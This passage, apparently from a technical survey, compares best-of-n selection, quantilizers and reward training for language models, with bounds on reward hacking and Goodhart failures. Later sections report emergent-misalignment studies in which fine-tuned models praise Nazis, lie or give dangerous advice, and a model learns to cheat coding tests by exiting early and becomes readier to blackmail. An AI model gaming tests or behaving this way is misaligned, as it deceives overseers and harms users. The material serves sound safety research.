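A scorer can do well on this measure and still be badly wrong about the target. Its average error there is Σ t(y)Δ(y), which equals Σ p(y) · [t(y)/p(y)] · Δ(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

√( Σ p(y) · [t(y)/p(y)]² ) · √( Σ p(y) · Δ(y)² ) = √(C · ε²).

Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method suffers a loss of this order in the worst case. For any method and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a true reward, a scorer with mean squared error at most ε² and a target with coefficient at most C for which the method's average true reward falls short of the target's by at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). The bound doesn't depend on the number of samples, so extra computation cannot lower it.

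For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the scorer's root-mean-square error is 0.01, and the target is a class of responses that the base model produces once in 10,000 draws. Then C · ε² = 1, and the unavoidable shortfall is 0.25. An error of 1 on responses with a total probability of one in 10,000 is enough to account for all of ε², so a scorer with a small average error may still carry no information about the target responses.

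The bound describes the worst case, and a particular scorer may do much better. In the split-harm example, the scorer is wrong by 3 points on responses with a total probability of 0.001, so ε² = 0.009. The strict filter's output has a coefficient of 1/0.091, or about 11, so the bound allows an average scoring error of up to 0.31, but the actual average is 0.033. A scorer reaches the bound only if it is wrong by the same amount on every response that selection favours and right about all the others.

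The dependence on coverage remains when the scorer only compares pairs of answers instead of giving them numerical scores. For such scorers, *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) finds upper and lower bounds that both scale with the product of a coverage measure and the scorer's error.

### Why best-of-n improves and then gets worse

Drawing more candidates has two effects on best-of-n. Huang and colleagues bound its shortfall by a sum of two terms which, leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the rewards, are

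C/n + √(n · ε²).

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response as good as the target. The second term rises with n. Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n, so the coverage coefficient of its output is at most n, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument bounds the average scoring error by √(n · ε²). The researchers also construct cases in which the loss does grow this way.

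Choosing n well balances the two terms, but the loss can still be of order ε^(2/3), while the general lower bound is of order ε. Ignoring constants, if ε = 0.001, the loss is 0.01 and the bound is 0.001. This gap disappears when every answer is either right or wrong, because the best target then raises the probability of all right answers by the same factor, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

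Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses to each problem and drew subsamples from them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with a weak scorer of 1.4 billion parameters first raised accuracy and then lowered it as n grew, while the selected responses' scores kept rising. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and n = 8,192, accuracy ended 5.6% below that of a single unselected response. The damage depended heavily on the scorer, since scorers of 3 and 7 billion parameters gave gains of 12% to 13% at the same n.

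How soon the decline begins depends on the upper tails of the scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for scores with normal distributions. Let correct answers have mean score μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones μ_w and σ_w. If μ_c > μ_w, going from one candidate to two improves accuracy. If also σ_w > σ_c, the best-scoring wrong answer eventually overtakes the best-scoring correct one, at roughly

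n\* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / [ 2 · (σ_w − σ_c)² ] ).

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, n\* is about 3,000, but at 1.5 it is about 7. The formula gives only the rough scale of the best n, but it shows that a modest difference in spread can determine whether a thousand samples help or hurt. A test with a few candidates would not reveal that difference.

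In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove that the expected true reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. If there is a peak, a developer can therefore search for it. Their method, HedgeTune, runs this search once, offline, using a small set of responses with both scores and true ratings. Someone has to supply the true ratings, though, and the best n may differ from prompt to prompt.

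### A pessimistic sampler

Best-of-n uses n both to find good candidates and to limit how far it departs from the base model, and these pull in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues separate them with a rejection sampler they call InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of the amplification and so makes large amplification much more expensive. The resulting weight is

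w(y) = max{ 0, (score(y) − λ) / β }.

The sampler draws a batch of responses and sets λ so that their weights average one. It then goes through a batch of draws, accepting each with probability w(y)/M, where M is the largest possible weight, and returns the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary draw. For rewards between 0 and R, M is at most 1 + R/β. So β limits the amplification, and a larger batch only makes the sampling more accurate.

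When β is about √(ε²/C), the shortfall is of order √(C · ε²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. A developer rarely knows ε² or C. For any fixed β, though, the sampler's performance stays above some level however many samples it draws. Huang and colleagues add that exponential tilting can miss the optimal rate for every β. It may also need a number of draws that grows like exp(R/β) instead of R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those are about 22,000 and 10.

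On GSM8K with the weakest scorer, the pessimistic sampler finished 0.9% above the base model, which is within the margin of error, while best-of-n finished 5.6% below it. With the two larger scorers, the methods were about equal. The researchers tuned β for this comparison but fixed n at 8,192, which favours their method. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n with a tuned n mostly did better in those experiments, in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed.

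The sampler is pessimistic only in that it amplifies less. In the split-harm example at β = 0.5, it returns excellent answers with probability 0.254 and missed harm with probability 0.0028, so the ratio of excellent answers to missed harm is still 90 to 1.

### Quantilizers

Sriraman and Block measure a scorer's error by how often it misorders two typical responses. Even with error measured this way, best-of-n gets worse at large n. They prevent this with a simpler rule that draws N responses and returns one at random from the N/M that score highest. As N grows, this approaches sampling from the highest-scoring 1/M of the base distribution, and no response ever becomes more than M times as likely as under the base model. They prove that the rule is optimal for win rate when M is well chosen, but they expect that developers who can tune n will usually still choose best-of-n.

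Jessica Taylor had proposed the same rule about ten years earlier, for a different purpose. She was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, and was looking for an alternative to agents that maximise a utility function. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the worry with a stock-trading agent whose utility function counts only winnings, so that it has no regard for whether it causes a market crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, for example the actions a human might take. (Here q is a number between 0 and 1, not a distribution.)

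The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let h(y) ≥ 0 be the harm that response y does. A quantilizer gives each response in the top fraction a probability of p(y)/q, or less for responses tied at the boundary, and gives all others zero. Its expected harm is therefore at most

Σ_y [ p(y)/q ] · h(y) = (1/q) × the base model's expected harm.

A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% does at most ten times the base distribution's expected harm, and one that samples from the top 1% does at most a hundred times. This bound doesn't depend on the scorer, so it holds even if an adversary chose the scores. Nobody needs to know what the harm is, provided it is rare in the base distribution.

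If a rule makes some response more than 1/q times as likely as the model does, it can't guarantee that expected harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q, because all the harm could be in that response. Among rules that stay within this limit, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score, because it gives the best-scoring responses as much probability as the limit allows. For example, best-of-4 and a quantilizer with q = 0.25 both multiply expected harm by at most four, but without ties the quantilizer's win rate by the scorer's ranking is 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4.

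The strict filter in the split-harm example is a quantilizer with q = 0.091, which guarantees harm of at most 0.01/0.091, or 11%. The actual harm is 1.1%, because the scorer catches nine tenths of it.

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the base distribution. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer can make a harmful response up to 100 times as likely. If 1% of base responses are seriously harmful, the upper limit on harmful responses is therefore 100%, and the guarantee is useless. A base model trained to misbehave offers no protection. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can also fail when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The base distribution may then be acceptable only because large gains offset large harms, and a quantilizer can multiply the harms without keeping the gains.

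MIRI reports that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If the harms of separate choices add up, the total stays within 1/q times the base total, but this limit doesn't hold for harm that comes from a combination of choices. Suppose a coding agent makes three edits, each harmless alone, that together open a security hole. Quantilizing each edit separately with q = 0.1 can make each one ten times as likely, and the combination a thousand times as likely. Ranking whole sequences of edits brings the limit back to a factor of ten, but the system then has to sample whole sequences and loses the computation saved by selecting one edit at a time.

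### Scorer errors with heavy tails

Tilting and much reward training depend on a KL penalty to keep the model where its scorer is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper treats the score as true quality plus an error, and examines how quickly the probability of an error larger than t falls as t grows. The error is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

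If the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL divergence above zero, some distribution reaches that average while staying within that divergence of the base model. It does so by moving a little probability onto extremely high-scoring responses. Suppose a response from the base model scores above t with probability t⁻³. Raising the probability of scores above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 points to the average, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the probability fell as e⁻ᵗ instead, raising it to 10⁻⁵ would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

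In the heavy-tailed case, only one response in 100,000 has changed, so a typical user gets the base model's quality even though the average score is much higher. Kwa and colleagues find a similar failure when a filter's threshold is raised. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of accepted responses returns to the base model's average, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. If errors are independent of quality but light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted responses rises without limit.

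These results don't show how often the failure occurs. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on up to 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, though one model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a divergence of 13 nats from the original model. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and later reward models may differ.

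A developer can also prevent the unlimited version of this failure by capping the scores. But capping causes trouble when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, because a trading agent with capped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. The theorem shows only that bad distributions exist, and Kwa and colleagues think actual training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence.

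Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either, because a scorer's errors are probably not independent of an answer's quality. The features that earn an undeserved score may also make the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues use this dependence to explain why earlier experiments found that quality fell under heavy optimisation, even though reward models appear light-tailed.

Best-of-n avoids the most extreme exploitation of a scorer's mistakes because it will not draw a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average score of the selected response grows no faster than a power of ln n for a broad family of reward tails. The power is 2 for tails that fall like exp(−√t). This bound limits how far the scores can inflate, but it does not establish whether the selected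 responses are good.

They also show that replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a family that penalises large amplification more strongly, keeps the average score finite. One member of the family gives the same weights as the pessimistic sampler. To test the idea in training, Zhang and colleagues made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers between 6 and 10, and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Under the KL penalty, the stand-in's ratings rose and then collapsed while the training scores generally kept climbing. Stronger Rényi penalties reduced the effect. Raising the scores to a power preserves their order, so best-of-n would have picked the same answers with either set of scores.

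## How reward training differs from selection

Reinforcement learning samples a model's responses, scores them and changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. When the objective includes a KL penalty, the tilted distribution p\* maximises it, and any increase in the objective brings the model closer to p\*, as Korbak and colleagues show. Dymetman notes that this still holds when the choice is limited to the distributions one particular network can represent. If training reached p\* on every prompt, one draw from the trained model would be equivalent to one run of the exact tilting sampler on the base model, and the computation needed for selection would have been done in advance, during training.

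Actual training takes a limited number of steps, learns from samples of a model that keeps changing, and updates weights that all prompts share. Each of these can make the trained model differ from p\*.

### The policy-gradient update

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model in training the policy, written π here. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, draws responses from the current policy and moves the weights along

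∇J = E_π[ A(y) · ∇ ln π(y) ], where A(y) = r(y) − β · ln[ π(y)/p(y) ].

The vector ∇ ln π(y) is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Each sampled response moves the weights along its direction in proportion to A(y). Practical methods subtract a baseline so that below-average responses become less likely. GRPO, for example, draws a group of responses to the same prompt and replaces each reward with its difference from the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight is correct, it gets 2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, all the values are zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal.

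A response that nobody sampled gets no push of its own, but its probability can still change. After a small step of size α on response y to prompt x, the log-probability of some other response y′ to a prompt x′ changes by about

α · A(y) · ⟨ ∇ ln π(y′ | x′), ∇ ln π(y | x) ⟩.

The last factor is an inner product, which measures how much the two responses depend on the same weights in the same direction. The formula doesn't include the score of y′, so training can make a response more likely even if no scorer has ever rated it, including on prompts outside the training set. Selection cannot do this, because it changes the output only where someone applies the scorer.

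Policy gradients differ from tilting even when responses share no weights. A simple model could store one adjustable number θ_y for each response y and turn these numbers into probabilities π(y) with a softmax. Without a KL penalty, the exact gradient for θ_y is π(y) · (r(y) − r̄), where r(y) is the response's reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. If two responses have the same above-average reward, θ therefore increases more for the more common one, and the ratio between their probabilities grows. Tilting would multiply both probabilities by the same factor and leave that ratio unchanged.

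Suppose a model answers a question with a common correct answer with probability 0.20, a rare correct answer with probability 0.02 and a wrong answer with probability 0.78. The table compares reward training that follows the exact gradient in very small steps, without sampling noise, to tilting that reaches the same accuracy.

| Distribution | Common correct | Rare correct | Wrong | Odds, common to rare |
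|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.780 | 10 to 1 |
| Tilting to 50% accuracy | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.500 | 10 to 1 |
| Gradient to 50% accuracy | 0.474 | 0.026 | 0.500 | 18 to 1 |
| Tilting to 99% accuracy | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 10 to 1 |
| Gradient to 99% accuracy | 0.984 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 169 to 1 |

When the model reaches 99% accuracy, the rare correct answer is less than a third as likely as it was before training, even though training rewarded it every time the model sampled it.

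### No penalty, pass/fail rewards and early stopping

Without a KL penalty, a pass/fail reward usually has many optima, which Dymetman calls a degeneracy. A model that repeats a single correct answer scores exactly as well as one that keeps the base model's full variety of correct answers. Which model results therefore depends on how training happens to proceed.

Any positive penalty weight β restores a unique optimum. With pass/fail rewards, this optimum multiplies the base model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). Raising accuracy from 1% to 99% multiplies the odds by 9,801, which requires β ≈ 0.109. In theory, as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model filtered to correct answers, which is the same distribution that rejection sampling produces.

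Dymetman argues that real networks tend to miss this target because they cannot represent it exactly and the objective must rank imperfect candidates. In his five-output example, one candidate stays close to the filtered distribution and is valid 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is valid 98% of the time. The objective is validity minus β times the divergence from the base model. Calculating both divergences shows that the lopsided candidate scores higher once β falls below about 0.064. Lowering β to get more correct answers can therefore favour models that repeat a few of them.

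Other terms in the objective change the target itself. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimum when training also rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. If the entropy bonus has the same weight β as the KL penalty, the optimum is proportional to √p(y) · exp(r(y)/2β). The square root flattens the base model's distribution, so a response that was a trillion times rarer than another with the same reward becomes only a million times rarer. The paper also reverses the direction of the KL penalty. Together with the entropy bonus, this lets the optimum give probability to responses that have zero probability under the base model. Softmax models give almost no response zero probability, so for them the change in practice affects very unlikely responses.

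Stopping early limits how far the policy moves and can replace the penalty. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, describe an idealised method, exact mirror descent, whose policy after t rounds of strength η is

π_t(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(tη · r(y)).

This is a tilted distribution with β = 1/(tη), so stopping after ten rounds instead of twenty has the same effect as doubling β. Ordinary gradient ascent does not follow this path, as the table shows, but stopping it at 50% accuracy loses much less variety than running it to 99%.

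### Copying best-of-n into the weights

Best-of-n distillation is the form of training that comes closest to replacing selection. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the exact formula for the best-of-n distribution and trains a model to match it, so that one draw from the trained model can replace n draws from the base model. It combines two kinds of update. The first draws n responses from the base model, keeps the highest-scoring one and trains on it as an ordinary example. The second is a policy gradient on the learner's own responses, with a reward based on each response's rank among base-model responses. The first alone tends to spread probability too widely, and the second alone tends to concentrate it too much. In a test on summarising news articles with n = 8, an equal mixture of the two brought the model close to the best-of-8 distribution in both directions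 of the KL divergence.

Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-n is the solution to a KL-penalised problem. Ignoring ties, the reward is ln F(y), where F(y) is the share of base responses that score no higher than y, and β is 1/(n − 1). Because of the logarithm, bad answers fall further below the median answer's reward than excellent ones rise above it. The reward increases by 3.9 from the bottom 1% to the median, but by only 0.7 from the median to the very top.

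Distillation also compounds when it is repeated. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a single round makes the model only as good as best-of-n of the model it started from. But best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 model is best-of-4 of the original, so ten such rounds produce best-of-1,024 without anyone drawing 1,024 responses to a prompt. In practice, the model used for comparison can gradually follow the one being trained, as a moving average, which is how *Faster WIND* (2024) describes the method.

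Selection is limited by the number of draws per request. A distilled model is not, because it samples from a different distribution and the developer made the extra draws during training. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) gives a practical reason to distil. A system for live voice calls has to start speaking before it has finished composing, but best-of-n needs complete candidates. The developers therefore rescored weak turns from real dialogues, sampled alternatives and trained on pairs of the best and worst.

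Best-of-n scores the candidate answers before delivering one. A model distilled from it has only a learned tendency to give answers that would have scored well, and nothing checks whether that tendency still holds on a prompt unlike those in training. A developer can also keep using best-of-n and train the model to supply good candidates for it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* reports that such a model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones as n grows, since identical candidates would give the scorer nothing more to choose from.

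### How a learner can lose coverage

Both methods depend on how often the base model produces good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a coverage profile. For a target distribution t and a model p,

Cov_N = the probability, over responses y drawn from t, that t(y)/p(y) ≥ N.

Cov_N is the share of the target's responses that the model produces at least N times less often than the target does. Best-of-n with a number of draws proportional to N provably falls short of the target by an amount of the same order as Cov_N, so good coverage, meaning a small Cov_N, is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to work well. Reinforcement learning probably needs some form of coverage too, but that case seems less well understood.

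Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average penalty for predicting text badly, which a few very bad predictions can dominate. Suppose one response in a thousand is of a rare kind, and a simple model estimates that kind's frequency from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the examples include none of that kind. The model then gives it a probability of zero, and the model's KL divergence from the truth is infinite. But Cov_N is only 0.001, because only one response in a thousand is affected.

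Chen and colleagues' coverage principle is that next-token prediction improves coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy. The difference is large for long texts. Under a general bound, the coverage failure Cov_N is at most KL/ln(N/e), so a divergence of 5 nats would guarantee a failure below 10% only when N is about 10²² or more. In their tests on a graph-reasoning task, divergence grew with text length, but coverage did not get worse. In another run, divergence kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not always the best one to sample from.

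Good initial coverage helps reinforcement learning only if it lasts. Best-of-n always samples from the base model, but a policy-gradient method samples from the model being trained, and Huang and colleagues prove that this model's coverage can collapse. They construct a single prompt on which the base model gives a best response at least one time in six, so 26 draws are enough for best-of-n to find one with 99% probability. REINFORCE, started from the same model, at first lowers the best response's probability even as the average reward rises, because other fairly good responses gain probability faster. Before it recovers, the best response's probability falls to a level exponentially small in 1/√ε, where ε is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept. The number of gradient steps also grows exponentially in 1/√ε.

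The proof uses exact gradients and one adjustable number per response, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights can cause the collapse. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't help, because it must be weak for the policy to get near the optimum. If the best response has become 1,000 times rarer than in the base model, a penalty with β = 0.01 adds only about 0.07 to its effective reward, and the gradient then multiplies this by the response's tiny probability. The theorem covers one constructed case and doesn't show how often collapse occurs in practice, although Huang and colleagues expect it to persist in more complex settings.

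One remedy is to reset the reference after each round of training, so that the penalty measures divergence from the latest policy instead of from the base model. A strong penalty can then keep each round short and safe while the gains add up across rounds. If a developer solves every round accurately enough, T rounds of strength η bring the reward within ln(2C)/(ηT) of the maximum, where C is the average number of draws the base model needs to produce a best response. With C = 6 and η = 1, 249 rounds are enough to get within 0.01. On at least 80% of prompts, every policy along the way gives best responses at least half as often as the base model did.

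DeepSeek's training procedures and the methods behind the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models already reset the reference. Huang and colleagues' guarantees explain why that might work, but the complete guarantees cover only models that adjust a single layer over fixed features. Resetting also removes the fixed reference that limits damage from an inaccurate scorer. In the exact version, 249 rounds at η = 1 are equivalent to tilting with β = 0.004, which amplifies any errors in the reward along with the rest of it.

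### Changes on prompts that nobody trained

An influential view from 2023 was that post-training hardly changes a model. The LIMA study had turned a pretrained model into a good assistant with about 1,000 examples, and it proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that such training might only teach the model which of its existing formats to use with users. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing each token in post-trained models' answers with how the pretrained model would have continued. For Llama-2, the post-trained model's token was the pretrained model's most likely token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the exceptions were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". With a fixed prompt containing three examples, some pretrained models matched or beat their post-trained versions.

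These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. In an answer of 100 tokens, about eight would lie outside the pretrained model's top three, and the pretrained model gives each of those a probability of at most one quarter. It would therefore produce that exact wording less than once in 65,000 attempts. A word like "sorry", which may be a matter of style in most sentences, also determines what follows when it starts an answer to a dangerous request.

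In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a harder case for the hypothesis and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests answered with vulnerable code (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the vulnerabilities. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that the team had picked for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in controls trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

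Selecting for insecure code could not have produced these misaligned answers. Best-of-n with a scorer that prefers vulnerable programs changes the answers to programming requests but leaves answers about history or money unchanged. Even a scorer built to find misaligned answers to those other questions would be subject to the limit on amplification. If the original model gives such an answer once in 10,000 times, best-of-8 can raise the rate to 0.08% at most, and reaching 20% would take at least 2,000 draws per answer, whereas the fine-tuned model reaches that rate with one. Changing the prompt, however, can produce misaligned answers without training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which putting bad medical or security advice in the prompt led to such answers 2% to 17% of the time.

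In the original experiment, the model was trained to imitate fixed examples, but training with rewards can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers on narrow topics such as car maintenance, and the model became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suspect that training brought out something the model already contained. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature, associated with toxic characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment without further training, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

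The hypothesis was partly right, in that this training seems to raise the weight of characters learned in pretraining, but wrong that the result is superficial. One shift in a character's weight affects answers on every topic, and a KL penalty measured only on coding prompts would not directly restrain answers about anything else. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) summarises related work showing that a model can learn the bad behaviour narrowly if training includes a KL penalty, but that the broad solution fits the data better for the same size of change to the model's parameters.

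Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, show that how reward training changes a model's behaviour on other tasks depends on more than which outputs are rewarded. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, for example by exiting before the tests ran. The model learned to cheat nearly every time and became more willing to blackmail or frame people in simulated offices. In other runs, the prompt said that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to. Scoring the code alone would not have distinguished the two sets of runs.

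Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among twelve open models only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it consistently. It appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Other training data gives higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time after narrow training on medicine, finance or sports. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds the effect brittle and traces one apparently instant cure to a difference in the length of the training responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. The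 effect is well established in some large models, but its frequency in ordinary post-training isn't known.

A low rate of misaligned answers to standard questions can also mislead. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a system prompt asked it to fill in a code template.

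### Filtering with a detector or training on it

A developer with a detector for misaligned answers can use it to filter outputs or to help set the training reward. In the earlier example, where 1% of answers are harmful and the detector catches 90% of those, filtering leaves about 0.1% harmful.

The effect of training depends on whether the harmful answers that the detector catches and those it misses come from the same tendency. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful and the detector catches 90% of those. If both kinds come from the same tendency, training might cut both tenfold, leaving 0.1% of answers harmful without a filter and 0.01% with one. But if training removes only the harmful answers that the detector can catch, 0.1% of answers remain harmful, and a filter adds nothing because the detector misses all of them. That share may even grow, because the reward favours harmful answers that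 the detector misses. The detector score falls in much the same way in both cases.

The argument for training depends largely on results like those of Wang and colleagues, who found that training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. If good behaviour spreads as easily as bad, a detector used in training could improve answers it would never have flagged. Training also keeps its effect when users run their own copies of the model without the filter. It may work best early, before the model is capable enough to pass the detector without behaving better.

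The argument for filtering is that it doesn't change the model, so the detector's verdicts keep their meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained models that had learned insecure code on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the code. That training did not use a detector, but it shows that a model can improve on one kind of prompt and still have a problem on another.

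The same trade-off arises when a developer uses the detector to accept or reject whole models. Suppose half of all training runs produce an aligned model, and the detector passes every aligned model and a tenth of the others. The odds that a passing model is aligned are then 10 to 1. If the developer instead trains on the detector until every model passes, passing is no longer evidence of alignment, and the odds depend only on how often the new training method produces aligned models. Training on the detector is better than selection if it makes 95% of runs aligned (19 to 1) and worse if it makes 80% aligned (4 to 1). But if only one run in a hundred is aligned to begin with, about nine in ten models that pass are still misaligned, and the developer needs a better training method more than a better detector.

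A developer with only one good detector should generally keep it out of training, because once the model has learned from it, the developer has no independent way to tell which of these cases applies. With two detectors that make different mistakes, it makes sense to train on one and keep the other for filtering and testing, including on prompts that resemble the training data.

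## Whether reinforcement learning reaches behaviours that repeated sampling cannot

Reward training makes a model's good answers more frequent. It is less clear whether the training also produces correct answers that the base model would not have given in any practical number of attempts. Li and Liu call the first effect capability elicitation, which reweights behaviours within the model's accessible support (the behaviours it can produce in a practical number of attempts). They call the second capability creation, which enlarges that support. If reward training only elicits, anyone with a reliable checker and enough computation could get the same answers by sampling from the base model instead of retraining it.

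Nearly all the evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests. Researchers call training that uses such checks as rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They usually judge it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

### The pass@k test

Nobody knows a model's true success rate on a problem, so researchers draw n attempts, with n no smaller than k, count the c correct ones and compute

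pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With one success in 64 attempts, for example, pass@16 is 25%. The average over a benchmark estimates the share of its problems that the model solves within k attempts.

The usual argument compares the trained model with its base model as k, the number of samples per problem, grows. If training only made existing right answers more frequent, the trained model should do better at k = 1, but the base model should catch up at larger k because it can produce the same answers, only less often. By this argument, a trained model that stays ahead at large k must have learned to solve new problems.

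That last step doesn't follow, because ideal tilting with a correct pass/fail reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, so that its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 2.5%. The 9,801-fold tilt that raises accuracy from 1% to 99% on other problems raises the success rate on this one to about 50%. Pass@256 is then nearly 100%, although training only reweighted the base model's outputs. Whether this counts as creating a behaviour depends on the sampling budget, since 30,000 attempts with the base model would have had a 95% chance of including a solution.

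Ideal tilting also never lowers pass@k, so if the base model overtakes the trained one as k grows, training has made some problems less likely to be solved. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 20% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 61%. Shared weights or coverage collapse can cause such a loss.

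### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared many open base models with their reward-trained versions at different numbers of attempts per problem (k). In mathematics, the trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but at tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and in mathematics with diagrams. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 kept falling.

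Lucky guesses could produce this result, because they become more likely as k grows. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The base models also overtook the trained models in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. So guessing does not seem to explain the crossover, although the AIME check covered only six problems.

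They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. This is better evidence than whether a solution turns up in k samples, because it doesn't depend on luck. The trained model's solutions were among the most predictable under the base model, about as predictable as the base model's own most likely solutions.

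The comparison used only two problems, though, and an average over tokens can hide a single very unlikely step. In a solution of 2,000 tokens, one crucial step with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only 0.7%. The probability of the exact text is no more useful, since at a perplexity of 1.2 it is about 10⁻¹⁵⁸. How often sampling succeeds depends on the total probability of all correct solutions, which perplexity does not give.

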